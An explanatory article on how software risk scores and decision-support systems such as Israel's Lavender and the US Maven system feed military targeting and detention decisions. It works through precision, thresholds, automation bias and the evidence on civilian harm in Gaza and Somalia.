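# Automated risk scores in military targeting and detention, and their effect on human judgement

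## What is a risk score, and which decisions in war and detention can it inform?

A risk score is a number or grade that software gives a person or place to estimate something nobody can observe directly. That may be a fact, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group, or a future event, such as an attack on a particular road. Lenders, hospitals and criminal courts have used such scores for decades. Armed forces and security agencies have since adopted them to help decide whom to attack, whom to detain and where to patrol.

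The software is usually a decision-support system, which gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, the attack goes ahead unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

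### Building a score

In an invented example, an army controls a town of 1,000 adults, 50 of whom belong to an armed group, but it does not know which 50. It has files on 200 people from an earlier stage of the war. Investigators concluded that 100 of them were members and 100 were not, and these conclusions are the labels. Each file also holds features, which are facts the army could collect about anyone in the town. Three features are more common among members.

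| Feature | Members with it (of 100) | Non-members with it (of 100) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoned a known member in the past month | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Changed SIM card repeatedly in the past year | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Moved house in the past year | 40 | 20 | 1 |

Each doubling of the ratio between the two groups is worth one point, and the result is rounded to a whole number. Members were six times as likely to have phoned another member, which is a little over two and a half doublings, so having done so is worth three points. A person's score is the sum of their points and ranges from 0 to 5.

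A machine-learning model also produces scores, but from far more features. Instead of an analyst setting the points, software repeatedly adjusts the weight of each feature until the scores fit the labelled cases as closely as possible. Such a model can capture combinations of features that a points table misses, but its users often cannot tell why one person scored higher than another.

Before the scores can lead to action, the army must choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a case. Suppose it chooses 3, so that a flag requires 4 or 5 points, which means the phone call plus at least one other feature. If the townspeople resemble the people in the files, and the three features occur independently within each group, the software will flag 21 of the 50 members and miss the other 29. It will also flag 38 of the other 950 residents. These 38 are false positives, flagged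 cases without the trait. The base rate, the share of the scored population that has the trait, is 5 per cent. Precision, the share of flagged cases that have it, is 21 out of 59, or about 36 per cent.

Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag everyone who had phoned a known member, which means 30 of the members instead of 21 and 95 other residents instead of 38. Calculation alone cannot determine which threshold is better, because that depends on what the army intends to do to the people it flags and how much it minds each kind of mistake.

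The false positives are townspeople whose contacts and movements resemble those of the group's members. One might be a shopkeeper who takes phone orders from a member and moved house after a shell hit the old one. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks gives a similar civilian example in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). A pastor who befriends young men with arrest records could receive a "red" rating from Beware, a program that gave police colour-coded threat levels, simply for spending so much time with them.

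Labels are a weak point in wartime. The state must produce substantial evidence to secure a criminal conviction, but, as Deeks noted in a follow-up article in 2019, a military file's label of "threat" or "non-threat" has probably not been tested as rigorously. If informers had falsely accused some of the 100 "members" in the invented files, those errors would affect the points and therefore every new score.

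### Scores for people, for images and for lists of targets

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people debating "military AI" lump together systems with quite different faults. Three outputs are especially easy to confuse because each can appear on a screen as a number beside a possible target.

The score in the invented town rates a person. Israel's Lavender is a real system of this kind. It scores individuals from phone records, social-media connections and changes of address. Its typical error is to attach the wrong meaning to accurate data, such as the record of calls the shopkeeper did make.

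Object-recognition software produces a confidence value rather than a risk score. It may draw a box around a shape in drone video and label it "truck, 0.92". The value measures how well the pixels match the trucks in the training images. It can be read as a 92 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked the software's confidence values against known cases. Nobody can tell from the value who is driving the truck or whether the law permits an attack on it.

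A ranking of proposed targets is different again, because it combines certainty with considerations such as military value, urgency and available weapons. In the town, a suspected commander with 4 points could rank above a courier with 5. A high rank is therefore not evidence that the identification is sound. The targets also need not be people. Wood and colleagues describe Gospel, another Israeli system, as locating and evaluating buildings, bridges, tunnels and other infrastructure.

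One of these outputs can become an input to another. If software recognises a truck outside a house in a blurred image, the truck may become a feature in the householder's score, and the score may move the householder up a list. The officer reading the list may see no sign of the blurred image. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish outputs that describe from those that predict and those that recommend, and a single system can produce all three.

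### From finding a target to striking it

Two rules of the law of armed conflict apply most directly to attacks. Distinction requires armed forces to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers dispute what counts as direct. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, even when the target is certainly a fighter.

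Militaries organise the work leading up to an attack as a cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases in a guide for students of targeting. The table shows what people do in each phase and where they can use a risk score.

| Phase | What people do | Where a score can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | Commanders decide what the campaign should achieve | Hardly at all so far |
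| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts find, investigate and nominate targets, and staff put them in order | The main entry point: scores flag people or places, and software ranks the nominations |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate effects | Estimates of likely harm to civilians |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | A commander approves targets and assigns units | The score may be part of the case for approval |
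| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Crews plan the mission, confirm the target and strike | Confidence values for objects in live video, and alerts when a tracked phone reaches a given place |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge what the strike did | Damage estimates, and results that can serve as labels for later scores |

Blanchard and Bruun note that in practice the phases can run backwards or overlap. The time available also varies. For air strikes planned in advance, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American timetable of 72 hours from guidance to execution, including about 24 hours to develop and nominate targets. A separate, faster process handles targets that appear unexpectedly.

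A person's score matters most in phase 2, because that is where a name first becomes a possible target. In the invented town, 59 names would reach this phase together. What happens next depends on human review, in which a person checks a flagged case before acting on it. An analyst might listen to the shopkeeper's calls and remove the name. If no one makes that check, the commander in phase 4 may have little information except the score. The 29 unflagged members will get no review unless someone learns of them from another source.

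### From capture to release

Security detention means holding a person without a criminal conviction because the authorities think the person poses a threat. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows a state to intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and civilians in territory it occupies only for "imperative reasons of security". In conflicts between a state and an armed group, the treaties contain few rules on whom a state may detain and do not require periodic review.

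Before a capture, soldiers choose whom to seize. A membership score can inform that choice, just as it can inform targeting, and some raids are "capture or kill" missions that start from the same list. After the capture, officers screen the detainee and work out which rules apply. A state may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end without predicting what any of them would do if freed, so holding them doesn't require a score of dangerousness. For other detainees, officials must decide after a short initial period whether to continue the detention, which is the first decision such a score would naturally inform.

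Officials could also consult an updated score each time they review whether to keep holding a detainee. For civilians interned on a state's own territory, the Convention requires a court or board to reconsider each case at least twice a year; in occupied territory, the review should take place every six months if possible. The United States also set up reviews in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo. Deeks raised the possibility of requiring the military to release anyone rated "low threat" unless an official made a compelling case for detention. *Outsourcing humanity* (Hackett and Comninos, 2025) describes how software can also help run the detention site itself, for example by managing how detainees move around it.

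A review board cannot simply reuse the score that led to a detainee's capture. The points table in the invented town estimates membership, but the board wants to know what the detainee would do after release. A man who was a member when soldiers captured him can pose no threat two years later. To build a score for the board, the army would need new labels based on what former detainees did after release.

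### Two opposite errors

People who work with scores can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that output when it should be followed. An override is a human decision that departs from what the score recommends. Whether it is a mistake to follow or override a score depends on how accurate the score is, what the alternative would have been and what the decision-maker does with the result.

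In the invented town, officers could make both errors with the same 59 names. An officer who treated every flagged person as a member would be wrong 38 times, and ordering strikes on that basis would be an extreme case of automation bias. Another officer, who distrusts computers, might ignore the list and send investigators to doors at random. They would find a member behind one door in twenty, compared with more than one in three if they used the list, so the score was worth following as a guide to whom to investigate.

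Automation bias also covers inaction, as when a guard waves someone through because no alert appeared. In 2018 Deeks expected soldiers to be more prone to the bias than judges, because they work under greater time pressure, often do several complex things at once and are probably more at ease with technology. She was inferring this from research on other occupations. She also saw the opposite danger, that officers who cannot understand why a program recommends something may refuse to trust it and so lose whatever advantage it offers. Kristen Eichensehr, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2019, took both concerns seriously.

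### Deeks's forecast of 2018

The idea that armies would borrow scoring tools from American courts and police comes from Deeks's *Predicting Enemies*, which starts from the similarity of their problems. Judges and parole boards estimate whether a person will offend again, and police estimate where crime will occur and who will be involved. An army fighting a group without uniforms has to work out who belongs to the group, who would return to the fight and where the next attack will come. The older way to predict an enemy's actions is to study its written doctrine and apply it to the terrain, but this fails against a group with no written doctrine.

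Scale was another reason, since the United States had detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq and had to decide repeatedly whom to keep. Deeks suggested that if it had kept good records of what people did after release, it could have built something like a bail score from them. The Pentagon had also already begun using algorithms. In 2006 it used one to anticipate where insurgents in Iraq were placing roadside bombs, and by 2017 it had a team, known as Project Maven, building software to search drone video. But Deeks had found no sign that the US military was studying police algorithms as models, and she doubted that an army could match the data behind civilian tools; one bail study in New York City had used the records of more than 500,000 defendants.

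The forecast about targeting has held up best, although the clearest case of scoring people is Israel's Lavender system. Deeks wrote mainly about the United States but twice singled out Israel, for its artificial-intelligence companies and for how much it knew about the people it was fighting. Chicago's police had a list of some 1,400 people thought likely to be involved in shootings, which drew partly on the records of people arrested alongside them. Lavender uses social connections in a similar way, but any borrowing remains unproven.

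In the United States, decision support for targeting has spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations, had licences by early 2026. This bears out the prediction that software would recommend and officers would decide. It is weaker support for the prediction about scoring individuals, because they define decision-support systems by how they gather, present and pass on information, and don't include rating people as a function.

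There is much less public evidence that militaries have borrowed tools from the courts for detention. Deeks noted in April 2018 that press coverage of military AI did not mention this use. Seven years later, Hackett and Comninos of the International Committee of the Red Cross still described criminal-justice tools as something states "may be tempted to import" into wartime detention. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Deeks warned of a "double black box", an algorithm that is hard to explain inside a military operation that is hard to see into. Wood and colleagues note that what outsiders know about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

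## How have scores been used to choose people as targets in Gaza?

The most detailed public account of an army scoring individual people as targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, describes how the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark suspected fighters. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with software that generated targets. He shared their testimony with the Guardian, which reported it the same day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), so the two articles count as one body of evidence.

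In December 2024, The Washington Post published further evidence from documents and from interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Many of them also spoke anonymously, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so readers cannot tell whether any were among Abraham's six sources.

Some of the evidence is public and comes from the military's own officers. In 2021, Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals-intelligence unit known as Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name explaining how to build a "target machine". In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data-science centre, "Col. Yoav", described a working system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. The book and lecture are good evidence that the military could score people before the war. Evidence of how officers used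 the scores after 7 October comes mainly from anonymous sources.

### From known members to a score

According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli military had previously reserved the status of "human target" for senior commanders. Forces were allowed to kill a person with this status at home, even with civilians nearby. Officers cross-checked evidence of each person's rank, found the address and worked out when the person was there. Intelligence staff could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After 7 October the military extended the status to every member of Hamas's armed wing, which meant tens of thousands of people, too many to investigate by hand. B., a senior officer and one of the six sources, said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

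Lavender offered a way to find them. The software rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The ratings depended on features that known members shared, as in the invented town. Sariel's book listed useful features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Post's sources listed much the same features for Lavender itself and added being named in Hamas files.

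Unlike the town's training data, which covered both members and people the army had cleared, the data here probably included no one marked as cleared. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the 2023 lecture and concluded that the system in it, which it believes was Lavender or a closely related system, used "positive unlabelled learning". In this method, the software receives a set of known members and a much larger set of people whom nobody has classified, some of whom are also members, and searches for whatever distinguishes the known members from the rest.

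Human Rights Watch objects that this relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong a criticism of the technique itself, because analysts can test its output on people they later investigate. But the technique works well only if the known members resemble the unknown ones. If Israel had mostly tracked senior members, as B.'s remark suggests, then it trained the software mostly on commanders and used it to find foot soldiers.

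Lavender's training labels may also have been applied loosely. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data-science team that trained the system, said the team used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". A rescue worker's pattern of phone calls would then count as a sign of Hamas membership, and other civilians with similar patterns would get higher scores.

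Only one person made this claim about the training data, but it fits the errors that others recalled. They said Lavender had wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a member, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a member.

### A list of changing length

"Col. Yoav" told the Tel Aviv audience that staff ranked the results and then set the threshold. B. said that during the war the threshold moved with the demand for targets. Superiors "really shouted at us" for more, B. said, and on days when too few people scored high enough, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, roughly one resident in 60. B. said this was the peak.

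The length of the list also depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. B. recalled periods when it used a broader definition and the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". Lowering the score threshold admits people who look less like members, but widening the definition changes what the score is supposed to estimate, so it can add someone to the list without any new information about them.

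The 37,000 were people the software had marked, and nobody has established how many of them the military attacked. B. spoke of killing "thousands of people". The officers disagreed about how long the attacks on junior members went on. One, E., said mass bombing of them happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. But other officers said general approval to use Lavender's list came about two weeks into the war, and another said the military added everyone on the list to its tracking software some weeks after that. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior members came before the military relied fully on the list.

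### Where the one-in-ten figure came from

Before that approval, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had been right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Because of this result, the officers said, the army allowed them to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

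The 90 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of precision and does not measure how many members the software missed. With 300 names, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points either way, so the sample's size is not its main weakness.

A greater uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says they tested for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere it takes the result to mean that 10 per cent of the people on the list did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran a government, so a police officer or ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correctly identified, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were not fighters.

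The 10 percent error rate applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. At a lower threshold, the extra names would normally include a larger share of false positives. Even if the rate had held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. The rate also doesn't cover later errors, such as following the wrong phone or bombing a house after the target had left.

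The military stopped using one way to check whether the figure was right. In earlier wars, after a strike on a person, intelligence staff checked whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham reports that the army dropped this check for junior members flagged by software, to save time. Officers often learned only that the building had been hit, so they could not feed mistaken killings back into the software as corrected labels.

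### What the reviewers checked

B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and went through dozens a day. The purpose was to confirm that the target was a man, which B. could do by listening to the person's voice. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. Once B. had confirmed that the target was a man, B. needed only an assessment of the likely harm to civilians before a strike could go ahead.

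This check could not catch what B. considered the most common error: a member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Another officer said the list also included some minors.

B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human" in this process, but trusted the software more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago" and thought it had proved itself. This makes the account more credible, since someone who defends the method has little reason to understate how much checking there was. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, a profile published by a network of investigative journalists, some of Abraham's sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think the war justifies everything done in it.

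The Washington Post's sources described a wider range of practice. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation, although this range covers buildings as well as people. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people told the newspaper that the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

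The 20-second figure is one officer's description of one period. The claim that only the target's sex was checked has wider support, because it appears in both investigations.

### From a name to a house

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli system that proposes structures rather than people as targets. Media reports that Human Rights Watch relied on say its targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks in the hope that shocked residents will put pressure on Hamas. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. By 2 November 2023, the military had announced that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

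The investigations differ on how the Gospel relates to Lavender. +972 Magazine presents them as separate systems, the Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that analysts could query and that took in estimates from Lavender and many other algorithms. If the Post is right, a false membership score could help get an ordinary family's house labelled as a suspected militant's home, and the house would then be considered for targeting as a building.

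Lavender's list also fed a set of tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy. The officers said Israel's surveillance data linked almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. The programs followed thousands of listed people at once and sent an alert when one went home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. Junior officers could decide whom to track. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy is said to do, but could not confirm its technical details.

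A wrong assumption about who has a phone could pass through all of these steps. For example, if a Hamas member gives his phone to his brother, the calls in its history produce a high score, the tracking program follows the phone to the brother's house, and the reviewer hears a man's voice. The score and the alert both depend on the assumption that the phone is still with the man who made those calls, and the voice rules out only women, but an officer might count all three as separate confirmations.

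The Post reports that in some cases soldiers had a better way to check identity. They obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could show that they had the wrong man, but not that the database was wrong about someone. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people they had matched were still active members.

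Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. According to Abraham, it took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have fled. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten people was counted as having five. In previous wars, officers had watched houses to check such numbers, but they no longer did so, and one source described bombing a house where several families were hiding.

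A soldier described a similar method to the Post. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. A building with an occupancy of 25 per cent or less was marked green, which was enough to send it to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

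A strike could also miss its target because it came too late, even if the score was accurate. One officer described an alert at 8 p.m. and a bombing at 3 a.m. By then, the targeted man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military responded in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called some of the claims baseless and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify members of terrorist groups or to predict who belongs to one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives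 require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

The military said that commanders assess proportionality separately for every target, using the information they have before the strike, and that it does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft systems helped pilots drop the others accurately. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities, and of using civilians as human shields. It said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. It also said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing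 tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The military has taken the same position elsewhere. It denied to +972 Magazine that it had a kill list and said its tools help officers build a case against a target. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the software in April 2024. The military told the Post that such tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. A web page from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes the military's intelligence tools as big-data processing of a kind that militaries and other organisations use worldwide.

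Part of this answer conflicts with what the military's officers had said in public. The system described in the 2023 lecture found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and staff ranked the results and set a threshold. This seems no different from trying to predict whether a person is a militant. The denial of a kill list is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because a database of scores becomes a list of targets only when someone applies a threshold and permits attacks on the people above it.

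Much of the rest concerns what directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts may be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

Two of Abraham's sources directly contradict the claim that proportionality was assessed separately for each target. They said that in the first weeks the military permitted a fixed number of civilian deaths for every junior member. One source put the number at up to 15 and the other at up to 20. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, also gave a figure of about 15.

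Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human analysts. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but a commander deciding from the report might not know there was a score to question.

### Trust in the machine or rules from above?

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) dispute that the reported speed of Lavender reviews shows automation bias. They consider the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their source is the Washington Post's investigation.

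That investigation supports them only in part. Its range of three minutes to five hours suggests that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere. But it also reports attacks with no corroboration and periods when only the target's sex had to be confirmed, which is close to what B. described.

Kahn and colleagues have a stronger case about the commanders' role. The military's leadership made junior members into human targets, and the army approved the use of the list after the sample. Officers ordered to treat a flag as settled may have had no chance to show whether they trusted it. Some did not need to trust it. One of Abraham's sources, an officer, expected the software to be wrong in some cases but argued that checking a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". Two experiments involving 2,015 Israeli military personnel also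 found more distrust of a targeting tool than excessive faith in it, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

Trust in the software still played a part, because it helped to produce the rules. B. said that officers checked names at first, but checked only the target's sex after finding that the software was right most of the time. The army's general approval likewise followed from a test that the software was thought to have passed. Where soldiers attacked without the one piece of corroboration that the rules still required, they may have believed the score, or lacked training or time. The Post's account does not establish which, but an order to skip the corroboration is not the obvious explanation.

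Whether the commanders themselves relied too much on Lavender depends on what they used it for. A list that is right nine times in ten would be an excellent guide to whom to investigate, but the officers complain that junior members were often not investigated.

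## What is known about Maven and civilian harm in American strikes?

The United States has no publicly known counterpart to Lavender. Its main targeting software, Maven, deals mostly with objects and places, and public accounts do not describe it rating individual people as likely members of an armed group. It can still contribute to an attack on civilians, for example by drawing attention to a vehicle without showing who is inside. Journalists and the British monitoring group Airwars have looked into whether it contributed to civilian deaths in Somalia, Syria and Iran. Their evidence is thin because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software.

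### What Maven does

Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project, but left in 2018 after protests about its role in targeting. Palantir, an American data company, replaced it and supplied the Maven Smart System, which officers use today. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the system's two main parts. Computer vision marks people and vehicles in images and video, and a single display merges drone footage, satellite images, radar and written reports.

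Suppose a drone films a road and the vision software marks a lorry. The platform shows the lorry on a map beside an informer's report of a weapons delivery. An analyst who thinks the lorry is carrying the weapons proposes it as a target, and the system passes the proposal to a commander, who approves or rejects it. The software's confidence value covers only the label "lorry". The analyst inferred the link between the lorry and the weapons, and no number on the screen measures how sound that inference is.

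In a commentary that ScheerPost republished, Brian Hudson writes that American forces used Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, to suggest coordinates and rank targets in Iran. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not directly create targets.

Maven comes closest to assessing individual people through "pattern-of-life analysis", which Shabibi lists among the project's aims. Analysts use this term for studying someone's routine, such as where he sleeps and whom he visits, to work out who he is or what he is doing. An army could build a membership score from such data, as Israel did, but there is no public evidence that Maven contains one.

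Maven's early vision models often performed poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, relays figures from a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first generation had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. "Detection accuracy" could refer to missed objects, false detections or both, so these figures cannot be converted into precision. They also describe models many generations old.

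### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Two figures are usually cited as evidence of Maven's speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reported the first. With the Maven Smart System, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares a corps that had developed its methods in exercises with a staff fighting a real war. It also measures only labour, so it doesn't show whether the smaller team makes more or fewer mistakes.

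The second figure comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is an average of more than one target every 90 seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes the 1,000 figure to US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the American campaign.

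The figure of one target every 90 seconds shows how fast the forces could strike, not how fast software found targets and officers vetted them. Armies prepare the targets for the opening day of a planned war in advance, and under the 72-hour American timetable, analysts would have finished developing most of them before the first missile was fired. The Pentagon has published no figures on how long a person spent examining each target.

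American forces kept up the pace after the first day, hitting 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Citing Reuters, Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. If so, Maven's involvement in a mistaken strike is weak evidence that the software caused the mistake, since it was also involved in nearly all the other strikes.

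Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, and the war was still continuing in late November.

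### Somalia before and after December 2017

The only statistical comparison of civilian harm with and without Maven comes from Somalia, where the United States has fought the armed group al-Shabaab for well over a decade. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived there in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by Namir Shabibi, titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* in The Intercept. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. The counts below are the article's figures as given by Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

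| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike.

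That rise is much less certain than the growth in strikes. It is a rise from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. Even if the risk of harming civilians had not changed, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in four. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a single attack can kill many people.

The military's figures are far lower. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, still maintained in February 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids there had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. But its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command had tracked these allegations but had not accepted them.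 Airwars' totals are also uncertain, because they are minimum counts of reported deaths, including some in strikes that the United States has not acknowledged.

Looser rules for strikes are also a strong rival explanation for the increase. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that for most of the Obama presidency, forces could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The new directive let Africa Command kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties.

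Looser rules would likely produce both changes in the table. They enlarge the group of people forces may attack, which means more strikes, and they permit attacks with a greater risk to bystanders, which means more deaths per strike. The Intercept also notes that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military came to use private contractors more.

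The timing does not show whether the looser rules or Maven were responsible. The rules took effect eight or nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines more than a year under the old rules with several months under the new ones. A month-by-month count would help, because Maven could not have caused a jump in the spring of 2017 but would be a more plausible cause of one in early 2018. The two may also have worked together, since software that finds more possible targets leads to more strikes only if the rules allow officers to attack them.

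To test whether Maven affected civilian harm, researchers would need a record of which strikes used it, so that they could compare those strikes with others made under the same rules. The Pentagon has not released one, and according to the investigation itself, it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about the software's role. The available comparison therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian harm. It also does not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, although harm might have risen even more without it.

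Researchers could not repeat the comparison today from official data. Africa Command counts at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but last year it stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm.

### The vehicle at Barisha

More is known about Maven's part in one attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

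A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of vehicle detection would count this case as a success. The disputed judgement is that the vehicle was a threat, and Manson does not attribute it to Maven. But the attack might not have happened without the detection, because the observers had overlooked the men until then.

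Shabibi calls the attack "AI-powered", which goes further than the evidence. The public record does not show what else the commander knew or whether anyone had time to look more closely. When Airwars and The Intercept questioned Palantir, a spokesperson replied in general terms that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

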